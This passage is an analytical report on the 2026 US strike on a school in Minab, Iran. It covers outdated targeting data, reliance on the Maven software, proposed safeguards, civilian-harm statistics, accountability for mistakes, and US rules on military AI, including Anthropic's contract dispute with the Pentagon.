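KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, an early CNN report, already included the state media figure. The prosecutor gave his lower total in April and called it final. The first figure may therefore have been an overcount from the confused days after the attack, although nobody has explained the gap.

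### What the inquiries have found

The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. Weapons experts identified Tomahawk fragments, verified video shows a Tomahawk hitting the base next door, and no other country in the war is known to use the missile. By early March a preliminary military review had found the United States likely responsible. Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon staff knew within hours. The government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and by June, according to Airwars, it had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base.

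The causes are less certain because the main evidence is still secret. A general from outside Central Command led the full inquiry and submitted his findings in April, and Central Command has held them since. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that the military also did not order the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts examine all the imagery and other intelligence on a strike. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay was because the failures went back years and needed more study. But other sources said Central Command had restricted what the inquiry learned from its interviews to a few officers. Commanders still attacking Iran therefore could not use it to avoid similar mistakes.

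In mid-October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the findings at least until after the elections on 3 November. The officials Bloomberg interviewed called the inquiry nearly complete, while the Pentagon said it was continuing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but that deadline would have no effect as long as the Pentagon could say the work was unfinished.

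In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property. Hindustan Times notes that the 18-page report is not binding. The White House did not address the finding about verification. Its spokeswoman said that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

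Just Security had been more cautious about whether the strike was a war crime when only the preliminary findings were known, because it then appeared that nobody who handled the target had known it was a school. But it agreed about verification, since the building was a fixed target, its new use was visible in unclassified images, and the planners had ways to check.

### Bad data, or too much trust in Maven

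Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti in March that humans were to blame because they had gathered the intelligence, kept the target list and missed the changes in the satellite images. They said that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that this base had been known for years. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) that month also thought the strike reflected a common human error in wartime. Palantir says that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

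The officials involved in the inquiry blame the data, but they also say that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent information. It isn't clear why they expected this. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of such software often come to believe it does things the contract doesn't promise.

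Palantir's statement is consistent with the officials' account. If some staff relied on Maven to find stale records, and Palantir had never taken on that job, then nobody was doing it for those staff. This would be a form of automation bias in which people overlook a problem because no alert appears.

The bad record was still the more basic cause. If someone had corrected it in 2019, the building would not have entered Maven as a military target, however much staff trusted the software. Even without Maven, planners might well have chosen the site by hand, because the Guard's navy was a priority. The United States made a similar mistake in 1999, before it had such software, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

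Maven could still have made the mistake harder to catch. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify faulty intelligence it did not create. Just Security similarly argues that an old label may look more reliable once it has passed through modern software. A planner who finds a building on a ranked list may assume that somebody has examined it recently, even if the ranking was based only on its military value.

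Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can compare far more images than people can. That may be true if someone has told the software to compare them. By his own account, however, reviewers would send a site for comparison only after noticing something odd, and nobody seems to have done so with Minab in those last days.

The table sets the reported failures against the conditions for safe use discussed earlier.

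| Step | What went wrong | Condition that failed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the target record | The military label outlived the naval building | Current data | Strong: satellite images, officials |
| The 2019 note | It stayed in an unconnected system | Traceable data | Officials quoted by Bloomberg |
| Age warnings | Commanders bypassed them | Time and information for review | CNN's sources; unconfirmed |
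| Preparing the list | Staff rushed to finalise targets | Time for review | Officials quoted by Bloomberg |
| Using Maven | Some staff expected it to find stale data | A narrow task, tested for that use | Officials; Palantir denies fault |
| Civilian harm review | Nobody on the team saw the site | Information for review | Officials quoted by Bloomberg |
| Firing | Nobody could undo the strike | Reversible errors | Certain |

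The officials describe only "some" staff at the command and do not say whether the people who reviewed the Minab site skipped a check because they trusted Maven. Logs of what those reviewers opened, and a copy of what their screens displayed, would help settle this. If the screen showed the date of the last observation and the reviewers ignored it, the fault lies mainly with them and the pressure they were under, but the software's design deserves more of the blame if the screen showed only a label and a rank.

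### What each remedy would have caught

One remedy is to give every target record an expiry and a date showing when the building's use was last observed, not when the file was last edited. At Minab, this date would have exposed the problem before anyone knew about the school. According to CNN, however, the system already warned users about old records, and commanders could override it. The military would need a stricter rule that keeps an expired record off the strike list until an analyst has checked a new image. This rule would remove some lawful targets from the first day's list. For fixed sites, the military can avoid much of that loss by renewing records before a crisis, when analysts have more time.

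If commanders must be able to override the rule in an emergency, they should have to do it one target at a time and record a reason for each. Otherwise, a single decision could approve 300 old records. An officer who had to justify an override for a single building in the middle of Minab might have asked for a photograph first.

Automatic image comparison would have found the wall, the new entrances and the playground if it had used the right pair of pictures. Comparing February 2026 with February 2025 might have shown no change, because the building was already a school in both years. The software has to compare new pictures with the one that justified the military label, which in this case was probably taken before the fence went up.

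Such software would raise many false alarms, since military sites also get new walls and sports fields. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 fixed sites have become civilian, and that the software flags 19 of them along with 30 percent of the other 980. Analysts then have 313 sites to examine, of which only 6 percent have become civilian. At 20 minutes per site, ten analysts could finish in about ten and a half hours. The military can make this check very sensitive because a false alarm takes only 20 minutes of an analyst's time, while one from software that nominates targets can lead to a strike on the wrong building.

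Checking public maps would probably have been the easiest way to find the school. The Decoder describes a proposal to check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The search would have to cover every building at the site, because a search for the compound's central point might return only the naval base. Public maps also have gaps and errors, and an enemy could add a fictitious school to protect an ammunition store. If a map shows a school, the system should therefore hold the target until someone has reviewed it, but should not remove it permanently. If the map shows no school, that is very weak evidence that none is there, particularly in places that few people have mapped.

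Linking the databases would have brought the 2019 note to the people who prepared the targets. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one. The Pentagon is replacing its old database, MIDB, with a more automated system called MARS, but the project is years late. A new system also doesn't by itself correct wrong entries copied from the old one. Straight Arrow News reports that the outdated intelligence came from both MIDB and MARS.

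Someone must also be responsible for acting on a note. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what happens next. A simple procedure would suspend the military label as soon as an analyst recorded a relevant change, and restore it only when a second person resolved the question. The analyst in 2019 would then have taken the building off the list of usable targets almost seven years before the war, without having to prove that it was a school.

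After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many problems they miss. It is also unclear whether they would have caught the error at Minab. If they search only the data inside Maven, they can't find a note in an unconnected system. They would have had a better chance of catching the error with recent images or a public map.

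The Pentagon could test the software on the files as they stood on 27 February. But one known case is not enough, because developers can tune the software until it passes. A better test would mix several hundred sites whose use has changed with others whose use has not, and people outside Palantir would count the misses and false alarms.

The new checks could let more stale labels through if staff rely on them too much. Suppose reviewers working alone catch half of stale labels, and the software catches 40 percent. If the reviewers keep checking as carefully as before, and their misses are unrelated to the software's, only 30 percent of stale labels get through. If they leave the job to the software, 60 percent get through, up from 50 percent before Palantir added the checks. Staff at Central Command now have more reason to expect Maven to find old data, so their commanders need to tell them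 how often it misses some.

All these remedies create work for people who know how to examine a target, and the Pentagon has been short of such people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, saw no excuse for a command that does not verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. If the Pentagon adds more automatic warnings without training more analysts, commanders in the next war will have more flagged targets and, again, a strong reason to override the warnings.

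## Whether faster targeting spares civilians, and who answers for mistakes

Software that compared old and new satellite images might have saved the school in Minab. Supporters of military AI think similar tools could prevent much of the harm armed forces do to civilians by mistake. Critics answer that AI also lets a force attack far more often and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible when an attack goes wrong.

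### How AI could protect civilians

In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) ask how armed forces could use AI to protect civilians, whereas most debate about AI in war concerns how to stop it from attacking them. They wrote the report for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military. Lewis has studied civilian casualties at CNA for many years.

People already kill many civilians by mistake without AI. CNA (2024) traced more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm to four kinds of failure: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian surroundings, false assumptions, and not looking for ways to reduce the harm. More precise bombs don't correct these failures, because a crew that has mistaken a family for fighters will still target the family.

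The American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021 involved two such errors. According to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), the military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and did not see children outside the frame of the drone's video. Lewis and Ilachinski think AI tools might have helped avert a strike like this. They suggest starting with four kinds of alert, illustrated here with the ammunition depot.

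| Alert | What the software looks for | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Passers-by | People near the target whom a crew watching the target itself might miss | A customer walking towards the bakery |
| Changed scene | Differences between the image behind the casualty estimate and a newer one | Three cars outside a building that the estimate treated as empty |
| Swapped vehicle | Signs that a crew is now following a different vehicle | A bread van that leaves a tunnel just ahead of the ammunition truck |
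| Protected symbol | Markings such as a red cross or red crescent | A red cross on the roof of a clinic next door |

The last alert flags protective symbols such as the red cross. Many military sensors now work in infrared, which makes coloured symbols harder to see, according to CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023). Australian forces have tested symbol recognition in field experiments. But an enemy can paint a red cross on an ammunition store, so the alert can only prompt a commander to look again.

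These alerts can delay or stop a strike but can't start one, so a force can tolerate many false alarms. Suppose that 15 of 100 planned strikes would hit civilians the crew hasn't noticed. An alert that goes off for 80 percent of those strikes and 20 percent of the others would interrupt 29 strikes. Twelve of these would have hit unnoticed civilians, and the three strikes that the alert missed still would. The 17 false alarms would delay strikes and might let some trucks escape.

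But alert software can't detect people no camera has filmed. In Kabul, software that searched the drone's video would have missed the children too, unless a second camera had covered a wider area.

AI could also suggest less harmful ways to attack. Planning software can compare more combinations of bomb, direction and time than staff can, and might find that a small bomb at four o'clock would destroy the shells after the bakery has closed. But it will look for such an option only if its users tell it to count civilian harm against a plan. Staff can also use the time the software saves to decide whether to attack at all.

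The case for these tools is strong because they only need to notice some of the things that tired or hurried people miss, not judge targets better than people do. Lewis and Ilachinski question whether armed forces want them. They saw no military trying to field equipment because it protects civilians. Even precision-guided bombs, which armed forces often present as a protection for civilians, were bought to hit military targets more effectively.

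The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* quotes a Pentagon official who called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians. The magazine contrasts this claim with cuts at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, where staff fell from 40 to nine. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

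Testing these claims would require records of who was harmed and which software the staff had used. According to Oliverio, a Pentagon inspector general's review found that funding had ended for a platform that managed civilian harm data. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the September hearing that the military has limited ability to tell whether AI contributes to the improper targeting of civilians.

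AI should also be compared with simpler ways to reduce civilian harm. In the first half of 2005, by Lewis and Ilachinski's account, US forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties when they fired on people who seemed threatening at checkpoints and near convoys. They changed tactics that summer, and these casualties fell significantly. In Afghanistan, analysts searched records of harmful incidents for patterns and found, for instance, that aircraft called in to rescue troops under fire sometimes kept attacking after the danger had passed, without the approval an ordinary attack required. New orders corrected this and other patterns, and civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year. CNA did much of this analysis, so it is partly judging its own work. Even so, a force that buys AI alert systems and dismisses the people who study its mistakes could protect civilians less well.

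### More strikes, each less harmful

Lewis and Ilachinski distinguish the number of civilians harmed from the rate of harm, which is the share of strikes that harm any civilians. The rate measures how dangerous a typical strike is, and it can improve while the number gets worse. The same is true of average deaths per strike:

total civilian deaths = strikes × average deaths per strike

Suppose a force makes 100 strikes and kills 100 civilians, and then adopts software that makes each strike 40 percent less deadly.

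| | Strikes | Deaths per strike | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Same number of strikes | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Two-thirds more strikes | 167 | 0.6 | 100 |
| Five times as many strikes | 500 | 0.6 | 300 |

If civilian deaths per strike fall by 40 percent, the force can make up to two-thirds more strikes before total civilian deaths exceed the old figure. To make five times as many strikes without killing more civilians, it would have to cut deaths per strike by 80 percent, which is difficult if the extra strikes leave reviewers less time for each target.

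The formula can mislead if a faster campaign ends sooner. Suppose the force has a fixed list of 1,000 targets and will stop once it has struck them all. At 20 strikes a day it needs 50 days, and at 100 a day it needs ten. It makes 1,000 strikes either way, so cutting deaths per strike by 40 percent reduces total deaths from 1,000 to 600. The enemy also has 40 fewer days to shell towns, and hospitals go without power for a shorter time. Extra strikes can also save lives by replacing more destructive attacks, such as when a guided bomb on a depot means the force doesn't have to shell the whole street.

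But target lists are rarely fixed, and software that finds targets makes them longer. Israel's faster supply of targets in Gaza did not produce a short war. An average across all strikes can also hide the effect of the additional ones. Commanders tend to attack the most valuable targets first, so the first target may be a remote missile base and the 900th a junior fighter's home. Striking that home may bring less military advantage and kill more civilians than the average strike.

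The law doesn't limit the total number of civilians killed in a campaign, because the proportionality rule applies to each attack. A campaign of 500 lawful strikes can kill three times as many civilians as a campaign of 100, and no commander has to show that the combined toll was acceptable. To judge whether AI has spared civilians, outsiders need the number of deaths, the number of strikes, and an estimate of what the campaign would have looked like without AI.

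### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia is one of the few places where outsiders have compared civilian harm before and after the US military introduced AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, uses Katrina Manson's reporting that Maven's image software reached Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Airwars compared alleged US strikes in the two years before and the two years after that date. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

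| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many people on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

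The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes and at least 31 of the 153 later ones reportedly harmed civilians. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in four. The true change in risk could be anything from a fall of about a quarter to almost a tripling. A 40 percent fall would be hard to reconcile with these figures, so they are evidence against the claim that strikes in Somalia became much safer.

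None of this shows what effect Maven had, because strikes after December 2017 didn't necessarily use it. The number that did is classified, and the special operations troops in Somalia who first received the software soon disconnected it.

The rules also changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2019) reports that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. Before that, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) adds that lower-ranking commanders could now authorise strikes. These changes could explain both the additional strikes and any increase in harm per strike. They could even obscure a benefit from Maven. If the looser rules alone would have raised the harm rate to one strike in four, and the software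 helped bring it down to one in five, the counts would look the same.

The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period covers strikes under both sets of rules. Comparing those nine months with the period after December 2017 would hold the rules more nearly constant, but it would involve few strikes.

A wider study by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism examined 884 US and coalition air operations in four countries between 2007 and May 2025. According to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, the study linked the civilian toll to the rules on who could authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders could accept. It too used Airwars data, so it isn't an independent check on the Somalia counts.

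Those counts depend on which reports Airwars accepts. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007 from strikes that the United States declared or probably carried out. The new analysis gives a minimum of 104 in four years. It probably includes strikes with weaker evidence of American involvement, which would make its totals less certain. Most of the records from before 2019 also came from another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, so the change in who was counting may have affected the later figures.

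The military's own count is far lower. As of February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018 (The Intercept, 2020). If that count were correct, there would be too few deaths to compare. Almost every local report of civilian deaths over more than a decade would also have to be wrong, which is hard to believe.

The Pentagon could resolve much of this uncertainty by releasing a list of strikes that used Maven. Researchers could then compare strikes with and without it in the same months, under the same rules. They would still have to check whether commanders used the software mainly for difficult cases. Until then, the Somalia figures are good evidence that more strikes can bring many more deaths, but researchers can learn little from them about the software's effect.

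### The Barisha strike

Shabibi also describes an attack in which Maven reportedly played a part. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press about 300 metres away. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound, but according to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

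One of the labourers, a father of five named Barakat, later told the American broadcaster NPR that helicopters hit them without warning. He lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. His friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

If the men were civilians, as Barakat says, the attack was a mistake even though the software correctly detected a vehicle. The detection did not establish who was inside or why they were there. The software found something people had missed, which is also how supporters hope AI will help protect civilians. After such a detection, a commander may hold fire until someone has identified the people in the vehicle, or may attack them.

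Nobody outside the military knows what the commander saw on the screen, how close the vehicle came, or how long they had to decide. A commander whose troops are raiding a terrorist leader's compound has reason to fear an approaching vehicle. But by this account, the observers would not have noticed this vehicle without the software.

### Why a number can't settle proportionality

Even if targeting software never mistook a civilian building for a military one, a commander who wanted to attack an ammunition depot would still have to decide whether destroying it was worth the deaths expected in a nearby bakery.

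Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, accepts that AI may sometimes help protect civilians, but argues that it encourages commanders to treat the decision about whether civilian harm is excessive as a calculation. A commander considering a strike on an ammunition depot can't tell from an estimate of six deaths alone whether six is excessive. The answer may depend on whether the depot supplies guns that are shelling a crowded town or guns that have broken down, leaving the shells of little use. Two conscientious commanders can also agree on every fact and still disagree about the value of the military advantage.

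Armed forces used numbers in this way before they had AI. Dorsey's main example is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, which the United States and some of its allies have used. It sets a number of expected civilian deaths below which an officer may approve a strike without asking a higher commander. Officers may mistake this limit on their authority for proof that a strike is lawful. If the cutoff is five, a strike expected to kill four people for almost no military gain falls below it, even though the law forbids that strike. Software that produces estimates faster allows more strikes to pass the same test in a day.

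An early estimate can also influence later judgement, an effect called anchoring. Suppose the software predicts two deaths, and drone footage then shows 20 people queuing outside the bakery. The commander may raise the estimate only to six or eight when it should be much higher.

Defenders of estimates rightly reply that commanders need some idea of how many people a bomb will kill, and that without a calculation they have to guess. A cutoff can also restrain commanders by sending the most dangerous strikes to someone more senior. Dorsey sometimes exaggerates the limits of software, as when she writes that its data processing "disallows any kind of uncertainty". Many programs can report a range, and a commander would learn more from "between two and 15 deaths" than from "six".

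Her central point still holds despite this reply, because a person still has to weigh even a better estimate against the military advantage. An army could ask commanders to write down what they expect a strike to achieve, and why that matters, before they see the casualty estimate. This would make it harder to approve a strike just because the estimate is low. It would also take time, and at hundreds of strikes a day, commanders might soon reuse the same written justification for different strikes.

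### When everyone has an excuse

The law judges a commander by what a reasonable commander would have decided in good faith with the information available at the time. This is fair to people who must act in the confusion of war. But if the information came from software that the commander had good reason to trust, a disastrous decision may count as reasonable. Others who contributed to the decision may also have excuses.

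Suppose the army moved its shells out of the warehouse last week, the town now stores grain there, and a strike kills the workers.

| Person or organisation | Part in the mistake | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Approved the strike | The file and the software both called it a depot |
| Analyst | Accepted the nomination | There were only a few minutes to check it |
| Owner of the database | Kept the old label | Nobody reported the change, and others chose the target |
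| Software company | Ranked the building highly | The customer is responsible for the data |

All four excuses can be true at once. The Minab strike raised a similar problem, because Central Command prepared the coordinates from another agency's data, and Palantir says it is not responsible for that data.

Software can also make it harder to tell what people were thinking. Livingstone reports that the Claude model inside Maven drafted a legal justification for each strike. A written justification is normally evidence that an officer considered the law, but if software wrote it and the officer clicked "accept", it shows only that the officer had a chance to read it. Joseph Chapa, a military ethicist and former officer, told the September hearing that small changes in a system's input can greatly change its output, and that investigators may struggle to reconstruct how a complex system reached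 a recommendation.

### Whether command responsibility is enough

Many officers would say that the commander is responsible, as commanders always have been. Nobody excuses a captain because the ship's radar was faulty or a junior sailor misread it. On this view, AI is another piece of equipment, and a commander who doesn't trust it should not use it.

In criminal law, however, command responsibility is narrower. It makes commanders liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. In the warehouse case, the analyst made an honest mistake, which is usually not a war crime. The software is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. A prosecutor would therefore have trouble starting a case against the commander, however many people the strike killed.

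Armed forces can still punish negligence that isn't a war crime, for instance by removing an officer from command. The state can also accept responsibility and compensate families without proving that any one person was at fault. These remedies apply whether or not AI was involved, so the officers' reply is right in principle.

In practice, the military held nobody accountable for the Kabul strike, PBS NewsHour reported. AI was not needed to spread the blame for that mistake, which suggests that the gap in responsibility is older than the software. Pointing to existing rules is also a weak answer, because those rules often produce no result even when the military admits a mistake. In many cases, it makes no such admission. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) reports that the US military has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025, and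 Barakat can't hold anyone to account for an injury that the military says it did not cause.

Punishing whoever approved the strike would not solve the problem either. An analyst with 72 seconds per target, or a junior officer who can't see where the data came from, can do little to prevent a mistake. Blaming them may satisfy the public without giving the next analyst any more time to check a target.

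Command responsibility works better for decisions senior officers make before an attack. If a general orders 1,000 reviews a day from staff who can do only 480 properly, the general has reason to know that they will check many targets poorly. The same applies to a commander who uses software outside its operating envelope or tells staff to ignore warnings about old records. Investigators can establish these facts from orders and staffing lists without explaining how the software reached its answer.

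A commander can't correct an error that a software company concealed, or update another agency's database. The company should have to answer for known faults it didn't disclose, and the agency for reported changes it failed to enter. The commander would remain responsible for deciding to attack, including for attacking without asking how old the information was.

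## Who sets the limits and who enforces them

Investigators can blame a commander or a supplier for breaking a rule only if someone has written that rule. In the United States, limits on military AI come, or could come, from six sources. The Pentagon can rewrite or waive most of the first three on its own.

| Source of the limit | Whom it binds | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Officials and officers who develop, buy and field weapons | The Pentagon's leaders |
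| Targeting doctrine | Commanders and their staffs | A commander, in exceptional circumstances |
| Testing and purchasing rules | The offices that buy systems | Pentagon officials, or Congress for the rules it wrote |
| A supplier's contract terms | The customer that signed the contract | Supplier and customer together |
| An act of Congress | The Pentagon | Congress, or an official the act names |
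| A treaty | The states that join it | Those states, which can usually also withdraw |

### Directive 3000.09

Ash Carter, then deputy defense secretary, signed the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, and the department revised it in 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a May 2026 CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas points out that the directive leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation.

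This is sensible because a sailor facing a missile can't exercise the same judgement as an officer who has a week to study a warehouse, and a single standard for both would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But without a figure for each kind of use, such as a minimum review time, an inspector can't easily show that a unit has fallen short. The requirement also concerns how engineers design a weapon, and a well-designed weapon can still end up with an officer who has only ten seconds to think.

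All American weapons go through testing and reviews. For autonomous weapons, the directive adds a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding, according to the Pentagon's account in Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The Phalanx gun would therefore not need the senior review, but a drone that searches a railway siding for trucks would. In urgent cases, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the directive bans no particular weapon, so it allows any degree of autonomy in a weapon that passes every review.

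Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviewers are or whether the limit has held, because they don't know how many weapons the reviewers have refused or sent back for changes. When reporters asked which weapons had gone through the process, a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on any particular system, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

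As a partial remedy, lawmakers have drafted a provision that would require the defense secretary to notify congressional committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Committees could then count the waivers, but the public might not be able to, because the notices may include a classified annex.

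The directive also leaves out most of the software that helps people choose targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. Under that definition, a platform such as Maven might need senior review. One objection is that engineers change such software constantly, so a full review of every change would stop them from fixing faults. The Pentagon could instead require a new review only when the software is given a new task, for instance when a program that marked buildings starts to rank them for attack.

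On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. By early December no updated version appeared to be public, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished one. An annual review could help the rules keep up with the technology, but it also gives officials a yearly chance to loosen them.

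### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The directive is mainly for people who build and buy weapons, whereas targeting doctrine guides the staff who choose targets. American commanders must follow joint doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. The April 2026 revision isn't classified, but the Pentagon did not announce or publish it. The newest public version dates from 2018, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A member of Congress checking whether a unit followed the doctrine would first have to obtain the text.

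The revision's new chapter on the future of targeting foresees a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The revision also warns the military against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and its appendix on past attempts at automation says that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". It says AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply any. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tool they use.

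None of the warnings that Bloomberg quotes includes a number. An officer who approves 400 targets in a shift could claim to have exercised caution, and an investigator would find little in the doctrine to dispute it. A maximum number of targets per reviewer would be cruder, but it would be clear whether a commander had complied.

Bloomberg describes the document as the clearest sign so far that the Pentagon is focused on removing people from life-and-death decisions, but the passages it quotes say only that future war "may require" complete autonomy. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came from several years of work, including exercises and war games, and named the added material on civilian harm as one of its two main changes. By then, Hegseth had cut most of the staff who work on civilian harm.

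Even if a human is always in the loop today, officers use forecasts in doctrine to decide what to buy and how to train. If planners expect AI to start most actions by 2030, they may employ fewer analysts, and the military may then have none left if it later decides to return those decisions to humans.

### Testing and buying

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, because the people who develop a weapon have reasons to judge it favorably. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff. He argued that much of its work was redundant. Some of it may have been, since the services also run their own tests. But AI gives testers more work, because a model may behave differently after retraining. A smaller office has to test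 less often, test less thoroughly or rely more on the developers' results.

Purchasing rules could make up for some of this by setting conditions before anyone signs a contract. The Pentagon now buys most of its software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, which is meant to deliver working software quickly and improve it in stages. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested whether the pathway suits AI. They took two hypothetical programs, one with AI and one without, through the planning steps and checked at each step whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no guidance.

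The pathway gave good guidance on cybersecurity and on building software in parts. It gave weak guidance or none on training data, tracing a model's history, when to retrain a model, and what to do if its performance declines. Rules on human oversight exist, but they are in supplementary documents rather than the ones programme offices work through.

One office might require a targeting program to show the date of every image before anyone can approve a strike, while another might ask only for a button marked "approve". Both could still complete the main planning documents for their programmes. Lugo and Davis recommend a special route for AI within the pathway and changes to the standard documents. Their study compares rules with imaginary programmes, so it can't show how many real offices add such safeguards without being told to.

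The Pentagon's rule for programmers is much more exact. Under guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, a person must review and approve any change AI makes to code that safety or security depends on. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must treat AI-written code as unverified and record which models and important datasets they used. A purchasing rule for targeting software could be just as specific, requiring the supplier to keep every target nomination locked until a reviewer has opened the evidence and to log how long the reviewer spent on it.

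The Pentagon is moving towards a different kind of test for drones and robots. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October letter from the two officials in charge, Owen West and Max Strasiser, who want "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems the military buys in quantity. They promise not to declare a system ready on paper. This could spare soldiers equipment that doesn't work, but testers should find out before combat whether a drone confuses bread vans with ammunition trucks.

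Americans for Responsible Innovation wants suppliers to meet standards for robustness, human oversight and explanation before the Pentagon awards a contract. They would also have to provide a document listing the system's known faults and suitable uses. The Pentagon could then reject a system before committing to buy it. Each certificate would cover only the model submitted, so a major update would need a new one.

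### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic's contract banned the use of Claude, the language model that US forces used within Maven, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes this wording from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its other terms for national security customers.

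In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until the 27th to accept it. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. US forces meanwhile used the company's models in the war with Iran, which had begun on 28 February.

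Hegseth had issued two designations against Anthropic under different laws, and the company challenged them in separate courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in the first case, finding that the Pentagon had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of the company and had violated its freedom of speech. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

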